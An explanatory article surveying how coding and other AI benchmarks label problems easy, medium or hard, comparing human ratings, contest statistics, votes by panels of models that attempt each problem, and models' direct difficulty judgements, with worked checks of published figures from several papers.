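# Labelling coding benchmark problems easy, medium or hard by a vote of AI models

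## Why benchmarks sort problems by difficulty, and who used to do it

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems used to compare how well AI models write code. Each problem comes with tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the output. The model is given a description of the task and often an example or two. The grading tests are hidden, because a model with access to them could write code that passes those tests without solving the general problem. A problem counts as solved only if the code passes every test. Many benchmarks also group their problems by difficulty, usually as easy, medium and hard, and report a score for each group alongside the overall score.

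HumanEval, an early and still widely known benchmark, has all the basic parts of a coding benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They scored models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item passes its tests, averaged over all items. To estimate it, they drew n attempts per item (n = 200), counted the c attempts that passed, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, and its average over items is pass@1, the usual headline number, which is the share of items a model solves with one attempt each.

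A difficulty label based on which models solve a problem is reliable only if the tests catch wrong solutions. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked models' solutions to contest problems against increasing numbers of tests. Every model's score fell as tests were added, because some wrong programs that had passed the first few tests failed later ones.

### What one average leaves out

Suppose a benchmark has ten problems: six easy, two medium and two hard. Model A solves only the six easy ones. Model B solves four easy, one medium and one hard. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, but A is the safer choice for routine scripts, and only B is worth trying on anything difficult.

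Real scores vary just as widely. The largest Codex model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per item, but its chances of success on three example items in their paper were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On OJBench, OpenAI's o4-mini had a pass@1 of 33.3% when writing Python. It scored 83.3% on easy items, 51.3% on medium ones and 5.8% on hard ones. The overall score is as low as it is because 117 of the 232 items are hard. If the three bands had been the same size, the same results would have averaged 46.8%.

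Averaging can also shrink the score gaps between models. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) gave this as one reason for reporting each difficulty band separately in *LiveCodeBench*. If no model can solve half of the problems, a 20-point gap on the other half becomes a 10-point gap in the total.

### Tags, ratings and votes from contest sites

Benchmark builders used to get their difficulty labels from people, and the labels that took the least effort to get came with the problems. LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, tags every problem easy, medium or hard. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) says that easy problems call for basic syntax and simple data structures, medium ones for classical algorithms, and hard ones for complex combinations of algorithms or mathematical insight. About 24% of the problems in that collection are easy, 52% medium and 24% hard. Jain and colleagues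 copied the site's tags. However, the tags have only three levels, and descriptions like these leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them.

Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, grades difficulty more finely by giving each problem a numerical rating calculated from contest results. According to *CodeElo* (2025), a competitor rated 1500 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 1500 the first time they see it. These ratings are based on how people performed rather than on anyone's opinion, and they are probably the best human measure of difficulty that coding benchmarks have had.

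Dividing the difficulty scale into three causes trouble because builders use different rules. *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) matches its bands to the award levels of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team competition for university students. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a problem as easy if a world-class contestant can typically solve it in about 15 minutes. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) follows the ranks that Codeforces gives its users. Jain and colleagues, who took only nine of their 511 problems from Codeforces, left out anything that seemed too hard for the best models of the time.

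| Source | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 800 | above 800, to 1000 | above 1000, to 1300 |
| Jha and Jha | 800 to 1400 | 1401 to 1900 | 1901 to 3500 |
| Yang and colleagues | 800 to 1500 | above 1500, to 2400 | above 2400, to 3500 |
| Zheng and colleagues | up to 2000 | above 2000, to 3000 | above 3000 |

A problem rated 2000 is therefore easy, medium or hard depending on the paper, and one rated 1200 is hard in the first row and easy in the other three. A model's score on "hard" problems means very little without the cut-offs. Coverage can also be incomplete. Yang and colleagues' band counts for their three source websites add up to 639 of 790 problems.

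Where a contest has no such rating, benchmark builders have to use other data from contestants. OJBench does this in two ways. For its 159 items from China's National Olympiad in Informatics, it uses a difficulty score from 0 to 7, voted on by contestants who solved the problem. Wang and colleagues labelled scores of 2–3 easy, 4–5 medium and 6–7 hard. The scores exclude the views of contestants who couldn't solve the problem.

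The other 73 items come from the ICPC, which publishes no difficulty labels. For these, Wang and colleagues computed a score from the results of the real contests:

score = (accepted submissions / all submissions) × (teams that attempted the problem / all teams)

The score includes the second factor, the share of teams that try a problem, because teams assess a problem before deciding whether to try it. An item is easy if it scores 0.4 or more, hard if it scores 0.1 or less, and medium otherwise. Suppose 60 of 100 teams try a problem and submit 120 programs, of which 45 are correct. The score is 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.225, so the item is medium. If the same teams had needed 300 submissions to produce 45 correct programs, the score would have been 0.09 and the item hard. A fiddly output format could cause the extra failed submissions even if the underlying problem were no more difficult.

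Together, the two methods label 36 problems easy, 79 medium and 117 hard. A 6 from the olympiad's voters and a 0.1 from the ICPC results may not represent the same difficulty.

### Experts' estimates of working time

Ordinary software work has no contest results to show how hard a task is. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects, asks a model to edit the project's code until hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company hired 93 developers to clean up the benchmark by reviewing 1,699 items by hand, with three reviewers per item. They looked for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the fix: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four.

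OpenAI kept 500 items as SWE-bench Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% of these fall in the shortest time band and 52% in the next, with three items above four hours. It also reports that items with longer time estimates tended to have larger real fixes, which averaged 5 changed lines in the shortest band, 14 in the second and 50 in the third.

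GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the cleaned one. The cleaning might have raised the score only by leaving an easier mix of items, so OpenAI used the bands to compare scores at each level of difficulty. Scores rose within the bands too, which an easier mix alone would not explain. This is consistent with the cleaning having removed items that nobody could have solved.

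Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed engineers on six of the items. The four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so three of them overran. The two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as predicted. Six items are far too few to establish how accurate the estimates are. The estimates also assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, which the timed engineers may not have done.

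*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and evidence that leading models had been trained on some of the solutions. It no longer publishes scores on the benchmark. Such flaws matter for difficulty labels because a problem whose tests reject correct answers looks hard in any table of model results, even if an expert thinks the fix is simple.

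### When five people vote

All these methods use human judgement or behaviour that is only indirectly connected to the benchmark. *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024) instead asked people to label the difficulty of benchmark problems directly. The five annotators were postgraduate computer science students, each with at least three years of experience in Python and competitive programming. They worked without internet access or a time limit. Each labelled all 164 HumanEval problems and 164 drawn at random from MBPP, a collection of about 974 entry-level Python problems, and each problem received the label that the majority chose.

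The vote labelled 84.8% of HumanEval items easy, 14.6% medium and 0.6% (one item) hard. On MBPP, it labelled 89.6% easy, 10.4% medium and none hard. All five annotators agreed on only 39% of the HumanEval items, though Yadav and colleagues describe the consensus as significant. One annotator dissented on another 29.2%. On the rest, nearly a third of the benchmark, at least two disagreed with the label or there was no clear majority. Some of the agreement may also be chance, because "easy" was such a common answer. Five people who each called 80% of items easy at random would be unanimous on about a third of them.

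So human votes on difficulty are noisy even when the voters have similar training and as much time as they want. Yadav and colleagues themselves call perceived difficulty subjective and likely to change as a person gains experience. Problems that look easy to people can also be hard for models. HumanEval looks easy to postgraduates, but the original Codex model's best single-attempt score in 2021 was under 30%.

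### Why builders turned to models

Expert labels are expensive. OpenAI needed 5,097 reviews to have three people label each of 1,699 items, and it had to train and test the reviewers first. In a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, five engineers reviewed every task that an automated filter had flagged. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken and that the company has withdrawn its recommendation. The audit also used AI agents, because models can now inspect items at a scale that was previously too costly.

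Human labelling is harder for a benchmark that spans many programming languages and fields, because it needs experts in all of them. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) gives this as the reason for pairing human annotators with a language model when checking its items. Codeforces ratings and success rates exist only after people have attempted a problem in a contest, so a problem that a benchmark builder has just written, or that a model has generated, has neither. Timing engineers on new problems is possible but slow, and *BRIDGE* (2026) instead tries to predict human working times from model results.

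The other argument for asking models is that human difficulty may be the wrong thing to measure. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, scrambled the file names and made the instructions vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34%, apparently because the original wording had led it to search for a term that did not match the name of the relevant report. This is one task and one model, but it shows that the same change can make a task harder for people and easier for a model. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for people who write such tasks, says that difficulty for a human expert is a reasonable starting point and that testing against models is the best diagnostic available, though not the definition of difficulty.

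Benchmark builders who leave the labelling to AI models use a panel of models, whose votes decide the labels in one of two ways. In a solve vote, each model attempts the problem and the label depends on how many succeed, as in *FullStack Bench* (2024). In an opinion vote, each model reads the problem and names a difficulty without being scored on solving it, as GPT-4o did for LeetCode problems in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025).

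## Counting how many models solve a problem

*FullStack Bench*, by a team at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, is a good example of a solve vote because it names its six voting models and gives enough figures for an outsider to check the labels.

The benchmark has 1,687 problems in 16 programming languages, from fields including web development and scientific computing. Each problem has a Chinese and an English version, which the builders count separately, making 3,374 items with an average of 4.5 tests each. The table lists each model on the panel, the pass@1 that the builders report for it, and the number of items this equals. A figure such as 6.7B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

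| Panel model | Developer | Pass@1 | Items solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 62.57% | 2,111 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 61.77% | 2,084 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 51.45% | 1,736 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | DeepSeek | 48.61% | 1,640 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Alibaba | 47.95% | 1,618 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | DeepSeek | 41.88% | 1,413 |

An item is hard if exactly one of the six models solves it, easy if five or six do, and medium otherwise. A problem that only the two DeepSeek models fail has four successes and is medium, but it would be easy if the larger one had solved it too. The vote produced 1,466 easy items (43%), 1,184 medium ones (35%) and 724 hard ones (21%). All three counts are even, which is consistent with both language versions of a problem sharing one label.

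### A rule borrowed from questions about images

The ByteDance team took the method from a benchmark that has nothing to do with code. Zhu, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *LIME*, cut down ten existing benchmarks for multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures or write captions for them. Most models got the same items right and the same items wrong, so much of the testing effort told nobody anything. A panel of open-source models attempted every item. With N as the number of models that succeeded, the rule was:

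- easy if N ≥ 6
- middle if 3 ≤ N ≤ 5
- hard if N < 2

Zhu and colleagues also had to choose a cut-off for success, because a caption is rarely just right or wrong. They counted a caption as correct if its overlap with the reference captions was above 0.2 on a standard 0-to-1 measure. For two sets of questions about pictures, the cut-off was 0.6. A coding panel doesn't need a cut-off, because a program either passes its tests or fails, but the panel's labels still depend on how thorough the tests are.

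### Gaps in the written rules

Neither rule works as written. Zhu and colleagues have no label for an item with exactly two successes. They probably meant the hard band to cover "two or fewer", but they could have meant the middle band to start at two. They also say their panel has nine models in some places and ten in another, so six successes could be two thirds of the panel or 60%.

*FullStack Bench* has a problem at each end of its scale. The paper says it used the vote to "filter out" items that all six models answer correctly, but its next sentence counts six successes as easy. If it had removed those items, no item would have six successes. The paper also defines hard as one success and medium as everything left over, which makes an item that no model solves medium. That can hardly be intended, but if unsolved items were labelled this way, a few hundred of them would lower every model's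 medium score.

### Checking the labels against the published scores

The published scores allow a partial check. The last column of the table adds up to 10,602 successes, counting an item once for every panel model that solved it. The bands set a minimum for this total. Suppose that at least one model solved every item and that the builders applied their rule as written. Each easy item then contributes at least five successes, each medium item at least two and each hard item exactly one:

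5 × 1,466 + 2 × 1,184 + 1 × 724 = 10,422

This leaves only 180 successes to spare, so at least 2,470 of the 2,650 easy and medium items must have the lowest count their band allows. In particular, at most 180 of the 1,466 easy items could have six successes. That is very hard to believe, because when five different models can solve a problem, the sixth usually can too. A large part of the easy band should therefore have six successes.

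If the items that all six models solved had been removed, every easy item would have exactly five successes, which would explain the easy band. But all 180 spare successes would then belong to the medium band, and at least 1,004 of its 1,184 items would still have exactly two.

The figures make more sense if some items have no successes at all. There are two versions of events that fit:

- The builders removed the items that all six models solved, and counted unsolved items as hard. If 500 of the hard items were unsolved, the average medium item would have about 2.6 successes, which is unremarkable.
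- The builders kept the items that all six solved, and unsolved items fell into the medium band. If all six models solved half of the easy items, at least 277 of the medium items must be unsolved.

The totals cannot decide between these two, but either way the benchmark probably contains a good number of items that defeated the whole panel.

This conclusion holds only if the published scores come from the same runs as the votes. The builders ran the published evaluation at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so a second run should give similar results, but they don't give the settings for the vote. They may also have held the vote in one language and copied each label to the translation, which would make the minimum of 10,422 approximate.

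### Strong panels, weak panels and a panel of one

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge code rather than write it. Each item shows a model two programs, two repairs or two test cases, and the model has to pick the correct one. An item's difficulty label depends on the share of panel models that pick correctly.

Guessing is a serious problem here because a guess is right half the time. If six models guessed on every item, the ByteDance rule would label about four items in five medium, whatever their real difficulty. Jiang and colleagues therefore let only top-performing models vote. They don't name these models or give the cut-offs between bands, so nobody else can reproduce the labels. The vote labelled 1,616 items easy, 1,445 medium and 2,291 hard.

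On the hard items that involve choosing between two programs, 21 of the 26 models tested scored below the 50% expected from guessing. This is because pairs were labelled hard when strong models chose the wrong program, and other models often make the same mistake.

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) instead used older, weaker models to label a benchmark of mathematical questions drawn from research papers and an online forum. The panel was Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-235B, each from a different developer. A question is hard if none of the four answers it correctly, medium if one or two do, and easy if three or four do. These rules cover every possible count, although the written description of medium as "less than 50%" doesn't fit two out of four.

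Of the 111 questions from computer science papers, 69.4% were labelled hard. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty suits a research audience. But the figure depends on the panel as much as on the questions, and a stronger panel would have labelled fewer of the same questions hard. The weak panel has one clear advantage: none of its four voters is among the models the benchmark compares.

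Tencent's *AutoCodeBench* uses a single voter, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which the paper describes as moderately capable. The model attempted each problem ten times. *AutoCodeBench* discards problems the model solved every time and labels the rest easy if the model solved them more than five times, medium if one to five times, and hard if never. The final benchmark has 646 easy, 846 medium and 2,428 hard problems.

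Ten attempts by one model measure how reliably that model solves a problem, but not whether a different model would find it easy. The Tencent team noticed this limitation in less widely used programming languages, where their voter, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, was weak and failed to screen out easy problems. In Elixir, one such language, Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the problems, compared with 40.3% in Python. Between them, the tested models solved 97.5% of the Elixir problems and 63.3% of the Python problems. Many of the Elixir problems were probably labelled hard only because the voter had not learned to write solutions to them.

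| Source | Voters | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FullStack Bench* | 6 models | 5–6 successes | 2–4 (and 0, by the letter) | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9 or 10 models | 6 or more | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | strong models, not named | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 older models | 3–4 | 1–2 | 0 |
| *AutoCodeBench* | 1 model, 10 attempts | 6–9 | 1–5 | 0 |

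### How the panel and the cut-offs move the boundaries

Suppose, as a simplification, that every model solved everything that any weaker model could solve. With six voters, an item would then have five or more successes exactly when the second-weakest model solved it, and two or more exactly when the second-strongest model solved it. If unsolved items counted as hard, these two models alone would determine every item's label.

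In the ByteDance panel, the two models are Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which solved 47.95% of the benchmark, and GPT-4o, which solved 61.77%. About 48% of items would therefore be easy, 14% medium and 38% hard. Replacing the two weakest voters with smaller models from the same families, which solved 27.65% and 30.74%, changes the easy and medium bands to 31% each, although the items are the same. Replacing the two strongest voters instead with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which solved 65.62% and 64.73%, reduces the hard band from 38% to 35%.

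In practice, weaker models solve some problems that stronger ones miss, which is one reason the actual bands have different sizes. Still, a panel of stronger models should generally label more problems easy and fewer hard. Labels from a panel chosen in 2024 will also continue to reflect what models found difficult that year, however much later models improve.

The cut-offs matter just as much. An item that two thirds of the voters solve is medium in *FullStack Bench* (four of six). It would be easy under the rule that *FullStack Bench* modelled its own on (six of nine), assuming that panel had nine members. The ByteDance team labels an item with a single success hard, but it is medium for Zhang and colleagues and in *AutoCodeBench*, where "hard" means that no attempt succeeded.

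### Labelling items or throwing them away

Benchmark builders can use the same vote to label items or to filter them. Labelling keeps every item and sorts it into a difficulty band, while filtering removes some items. Zhu and colleagues did both, and dropped all the easy items because nearly every model could answer them. Together with other checks and some sampling, this cut the number of items by 76%.

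The remaining items separated the models much more clearly. The best open-source model's score fell from 80.3 to 66.9, while the score of LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older and much weaker model, fell from 57.3 to 17.2. The gap between them grew from 23 points to about 50. The other checks also helped widen it, particularly the removal of questions that a model could answer without seeing the picture.

Filtering has a similar effect on coding scores. *AutoCodeBench* discarded the problems that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite always solved, including about a quarter of the original Python problems. In a sample of 3,600 problems across six languages, this filtering lowered the scores of five other models by 18 to 23 points.

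Removing the problems that the voter solved in all ten attempts also changes what the remaining labels mean. An easy problem in *AutoCodeBench* is one that the voter failed at least once. A model's "easy" score there is therefore not directly comparable with its "easy" score on a benchmark that kept every problem.

### Items that nobody solves

An item that no model solves may be too difficult for the panel, or it may be broken. Its tests might reject correct programs, or its description might leave out the name of a function that the tests call. A solve vote labels both kinds of item hard, so broken items are concentrated in the hard band. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items are impossible to pass. They make up only 2% of the benchmark, but if the hard band has 100 items and includes all of the unsolved ones, they make up 20% of that band. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many such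 flaws among the problems that o3 often failed.

Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by reviewing every item that no panel model had answered correctly. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, first checked whether the question and its reference answer made sense. People then reviewed the items it accepted. One of the faulty items they show is a question about what a certain place serves, with accepted answers ranging from "gift certificates" to "gelato". GPT-4V can also make mistakes, and if it wrongly rejects the answer to a difficult but valid question, the question is dropped before a person sees it.

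Before the vote, the annotators of *FullStack Bench* considered whether each item was solvable, but the paper describes no second check of the items that all six models failed. The limit on answer length is at least one possible cause of failure unrelated to difficulty. The published evaluation cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and the longest reference solution has 2,720. The average reference solution has only 153, so the limit can affect very few items, and even those may have shorter solutions.

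*AutoCodeBench* gives some idea of how common broken problems can be. After removing the problems that were too easy, the Tencent team had another model, DeepSeek-R1, look for problems whose tests did not match their descriptions. Removing those raised the same five models' scores by 5 to 7.5 points, with o3 going from 28.1% to 34.9%. For scores to rise that much, the check must have removed at least about a fifth of the remaining problems.

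Six professional annotators judged only 87.6% of the problems valid in the six languages they checked. Roughly a third of the problems in these languages went unsolved by every model tested. If every invalid problem were among these, about 40% of the unsolved problems would be invalid. The true share may well be lower, because a model can sometimes pass a faulty test. A large part of the unsolved problems are therefore probably just difficult.

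The Tencent team also made a smaller version of the benchmark that leaves out any problem with fewer than two successes across all the models tested. This removes broken problems with little effort, but it also discards the hardest valid ones. Zhang and colleagues instead read every question themselves, whether or not a model had answered it, and removed 5.2% of those from mathematics papers and 7.5% of those from computer science papers. Reading every question is practical for several hundred questions but much less so for several thousand.

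Another option is to test stronger models on the unsolved items. In the mathematics set, o3 correctly answered 27.9% of the questions that all four older models had failed, so at least those questions were solvable. On a coding benchmark, one success shows that the tests accept at least one program. No number of failures shows that an item is broken, so someone still has to read the items that no model solves.

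## Asking models to name the difficulty

A solve vote needs reliable tests, and it can't distinguish an extremely hard problem from a broken one. An opinion vote needs neither tests nor a known answer, so builders can use it to label problems that nobody has solved, and it usually costs much less than a full attempt. However, the opinion may be wrong, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the error.

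### A published labelling prompt

*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) includes the full prompt used to label RepoReason, a benchmark that tests whether models can work out what a large program does. Each item is a line from a real Python project's test suite that checks a result, for example that a list has five entries, with the expected value blanked out. The tested model explores the project's code and fills in the blank.

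GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled all 2,492 items. Its prompt contained the blanked line and a record of what happened when the test ran, and asked how difficult the item would be for an AI system. The criteria were roughly these:

- **easy:** basic Python knowledge, code that reads straight through, and little to keep track of
- **medium:** library functions whose behaviour isn't obvious, simple changes of state, loops or basic algorithms
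- **hard:** deep knowledge of a field such as symbolic mathematics, many layers of dependencies, extensive tracking of changing values, or code that manipulates other code

The model had to reply with exactly one word, "easy", "medium" or "hard". Such replies are simple for a program to process, but they don't show uncertainty. A problem on the border between medium and hard can get the same label as one that is plainly hard, and the model can't answer "unsure".

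GPT-5.2 labelled 1,009 items easy, 838 medium and 645 hard. The labels predict results. The five models that Li, Su and Lyu tested, including GPT-5.2, averaged 72% on the easy items, 56% on the medium and 38% on the hard.

Some of this drop may simply reflect which library the items came from. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, supplied 1,000 of the items, and the hard criterion mentions symbolic mathematics. The five models averaged 42% on the SymPy items and 69% on everything else, so a judge that looked only at an item's library would also have separated the items by difficulty quite well.

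### Combining several opinions

RepoReason has one judge, so its builders had nothing to combine. With several judges, a builder needs a rule for turning their labels into one. There are four obvious candidates:

- **Majority:** the label that more than half of the judges chose.
- **Plurality:** the label with the most votes, even if that is less than half.
- **Unanimity:** a label only if every judge agrees. The builder drops the other items or sends them to a person.
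- **Median:** the middle vote after sorting the votes from easy to hard.

| Votes | Majority | Plurality | Unanimity | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy, easy, hard | easy | easy | no label | easy |
| easy, medium, hard | no label | three-way tie | no label | medium |
| 3 easy, 2 medium, 2 hard | no label | easy | no label | medium |

If three judges give three different labels, only the median produces an answer, and that answer is always medium. The medium band therefore includes both items that the judges agree are medium and items on which they disagree completely, so a builder who uses the median should also publish the individual votes.

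With three judges, majority and plurality are the same rule, because any label with the most votes has at least two of the three. A majority is weak evidence of agreement, because three judges who picked labels at random would still produce one on 78% of items, including 11% where they were unanimous. They would split three ways on the other 22%.

According to *SWE-smith* (2025), the time estimates in SWE-bench Verified are the majority choice of the human annotators, or the median where there is no majority. *SWE-smith* uses these labels to train a single model that reads a problem together with its real fix and sorts it into one of three time bands.

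No published coding benchmark appears to take its difficulty labels from a majority vote of several models' opinions. In the documented panels of several models, such as those of *FullStack Bench* and Jiang and colleagues, the models vote by attempting the items. The closest case is *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025), which studies whether a model's internal activity reveals if its code is correct. The paper had the code models under study sort the HumanEval problems into five levels, from very easy to very hard, but it gives no rule for combining their answers. One likely reason benchmarks don't use opinion votes is that their builders have to run many models on every item anyway, so counting which models solve it takes almost no extra work.

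### GPT-4o and the LeetCode labels

*Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, by H.M. Shadman Tabib and Jaber Ahmed Deedar, tested how well a single model judges difficulty, using 1,825 LeetCode problems. They asked GPT-4o for the label that best reflected the experience of an upper-intermediate competitive programmer. They tried several wordings of the prompt, kept the one that worked best on a sample, and collected one label per problem without letting the model reason first.

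GPT-4o matched the website's label on 37.75% of the problems. Giving every problem the most common label would have matched at least 39%, because 385 of the 1,825 problems are hard and the other 1,440 are easy or medium, so the larger of those two groups has at least 720.

The errors on hard problems went mostly in one direction. GPT-4o called 321 of the 385 easy, and recognised only 21 as hard.

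For comparison, Tabib and Deedar trained a classifier with LightGBM, a standard tool that combines many small decision trees, and it reached 86% accuracy. The comparison is uneven in three ways, so the gap is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks.

First, the classifier learned from problems that already had LeetCode's labels, while GPT-4o saw no examples.

Second, the classifier saw numerical details, such as the maximum input size, that the researchers had removed or reworded in GPT-4o's copy. A program can quickly check every pair in a list of 100 numbers but not in a list of a million, so the same task can be easy or hard depending on the limit. Without the limit, a slow and obvious solution looks good enough, which could explain why GPT-4o so often answered "easy".

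Third, the classifier used each problem's acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass, which a newly written problem doesn't have yet. Tabib and Deedar found that input size and acceptance rate were among the features that most influenced the classifier's "hard" labels. A benchmark builder therefore can't tell from the 86% how well a classifier would do on new problems. GPT-4o's score is also a poor guide to current models, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and answered without reasoning.

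In a second test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write new hard problems based on 21 hard LeetCode problems, with the same algorithmic core, large inputs and tight limits. This produced 385 problems. They then removed any comments about difficulty and asked GPT-4o to label each problem's difficulty.

| Problems | Called easy | Called medium | Called hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 hard problems from LeetCode | 321 | 43 | 21 |
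| 385 problems GPT-4o wrote to be hard | 0 | 384 | 1 |

Tabib and Deedar conclude that GPT-4o's boundary between the labels is unstable. The new problems may instead have been of medium difficulty, since a model can fail to write a hard problem even when asked to. The researchers didn't have people or models attempt the problems, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The 385 problems also come from only 21 starting points, so they are far from independent. Even so, it is strange that GPT-4o rated its own problems as harder than real ones that LeetCode calls hard. The writing style may have influenced the label as much as the task did.

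### Do newer models judge better?

*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a version of GPT-5. The benchmark has 769 multiple-choice questions from university courses in quantum science. Three researchers in the field rated each question from 1 (trivial) to 5 (challenging), and could skip questions outside their expertise. The median rating became the label. The model then rated the same questions using the same written criteria.

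GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction to GPT-4o, rating questions slightly harder on average than the experts did. The experts placed most questions at level 2 or 3, with an average of 2.68, while GPT-5 spread its ratings about evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4, which implies an average of about 3. The bigger problem is that GPT-5 may not have been able to tell these three levels apart. Minami and colleagues suspect that it avoided the extremes and chose more or less at random among the rest. They also suggest that long descriptions and many equations made elementary questions look advanced.

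The experts' ratings are also opinions, and the researchers did not measure how well people answer the questions. The tested models were not statistically significantly less accurate at level 3 than at level 2, and they averaged 29.2% on one question that the experts rated 2. A judge that disagrees with the experts may therefore still be right about which questions are difficult for models.

Medical licensing exams allow a stricter test, because results from thousands of examinees show which questions are hard. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked 12 models to rate 201 questions from a US exam for doctors (USMLE) and 158 from one for physician assistants (PANCE). The models gave each question a percentile from 0 (easiest for examinees) to 100 (hardest).

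The researchers compared the models' ratings with the real results using rank correlation and weighted kappa. Rank correlation measures whether a model puts the questions in the right order, where 1 means the order matches perfectly and 0 means there is no relationship. Weighted kappa measures whether it puts them in the right one of five difficulty bands, correcting for lucky matches and penalising large misses more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

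| Model | Order, USMLE | Order, PANCE | Bands, USMLE | Bands, PANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | .443 | .488 | .196 | .162 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | .394 | .421 | .107 | .055 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | .385 | .453 | .239 | .229 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .315 | .403 | .142 | .099 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .134 | .317 | .123 | .228 |

Newer models did better at ordering the questions by difficulty. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the 12 on both exams, while Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, was well behind. Xiong and colleagues note that the winning system in a 2024 competition on USMLE questions reached a correlation of only about .25, even though its builders had trained it for the task. A correlation below .5 still leaves many questions badly out of order.

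The models were much worse at choosing bands, mainly because they used only part of the scale. The three GPT-5.6 models never rated a USMLE question above 68 or a PANCE question above 72. They therefore put nothing in the top band, which starts at 80, although 41 USMLE questions and 32 PANCE questions belonged there. GPT-5.6 Luna's USMLE ratings averaged 17.5, when the average should have been around 50.

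The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred other questions with their real difficulty and had it write a description of each band. With this guide, Opus 5's kappa rose to .326 on USMLE and .245 on PANCE, the best of any model. Its rank correlation fell slightly, and the rank correlations of the other four commercial models fell further. The models seem to have learned from the guide where the boundaries between bands lie, but not how to tell which of two questions is harder.

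Newer models do not always estimate difficulty better. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports a rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. It also found that models agree with each other more than with human results, so a panel's errors may not cancel out.

The evidence suggests that the best recent models rank questions by difficulty better than earlier models did, but are still poor at sorting them into difficulty bands. However, none of these three studies is about code. Rerunning the LeetCode test on a 2026 model, with the numerical limits left in, would be more informative than any of them.

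Such a rerun would also have to specify whether it is measuring difficulty for programmers or for AI models. *PerfArena* (2026) tested 13 recent models on 99 LeetCode problems, 33 at each level, in seven programming languages. Eleven of the models had at least 90% of their solutions accepted at every level, and GPT-6 Astra had 99% accepted on the hard problems. A model that calls a hard LeetCode problem easy may therefore be right about current models, even though it is wrong about people. Li, Su and Lyu asked about difficulty for AI systems, while Tabib and Deedar asked about difficulty for programmers, and a good judge could give different answers to the two questions.

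GPT-4o rated problems as too easy and GPT-5 as too hard, so builders can't apply one standard correction and have to check the judge they use. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026), a proposal for sending coding tasks to the cheapest suitable model, describes one such check. People label at least 300 coding sessions using written criteria. The model's labels are usable only if the people agree with each other at a kappa of at least 0.6 and the model's agreement with them is at least 0.7. GPT-4o's LeetCode labels would have easily failed this check. The check is repeated every quarter and whenever the judge changes.

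### Collecting scores before drawing the bands

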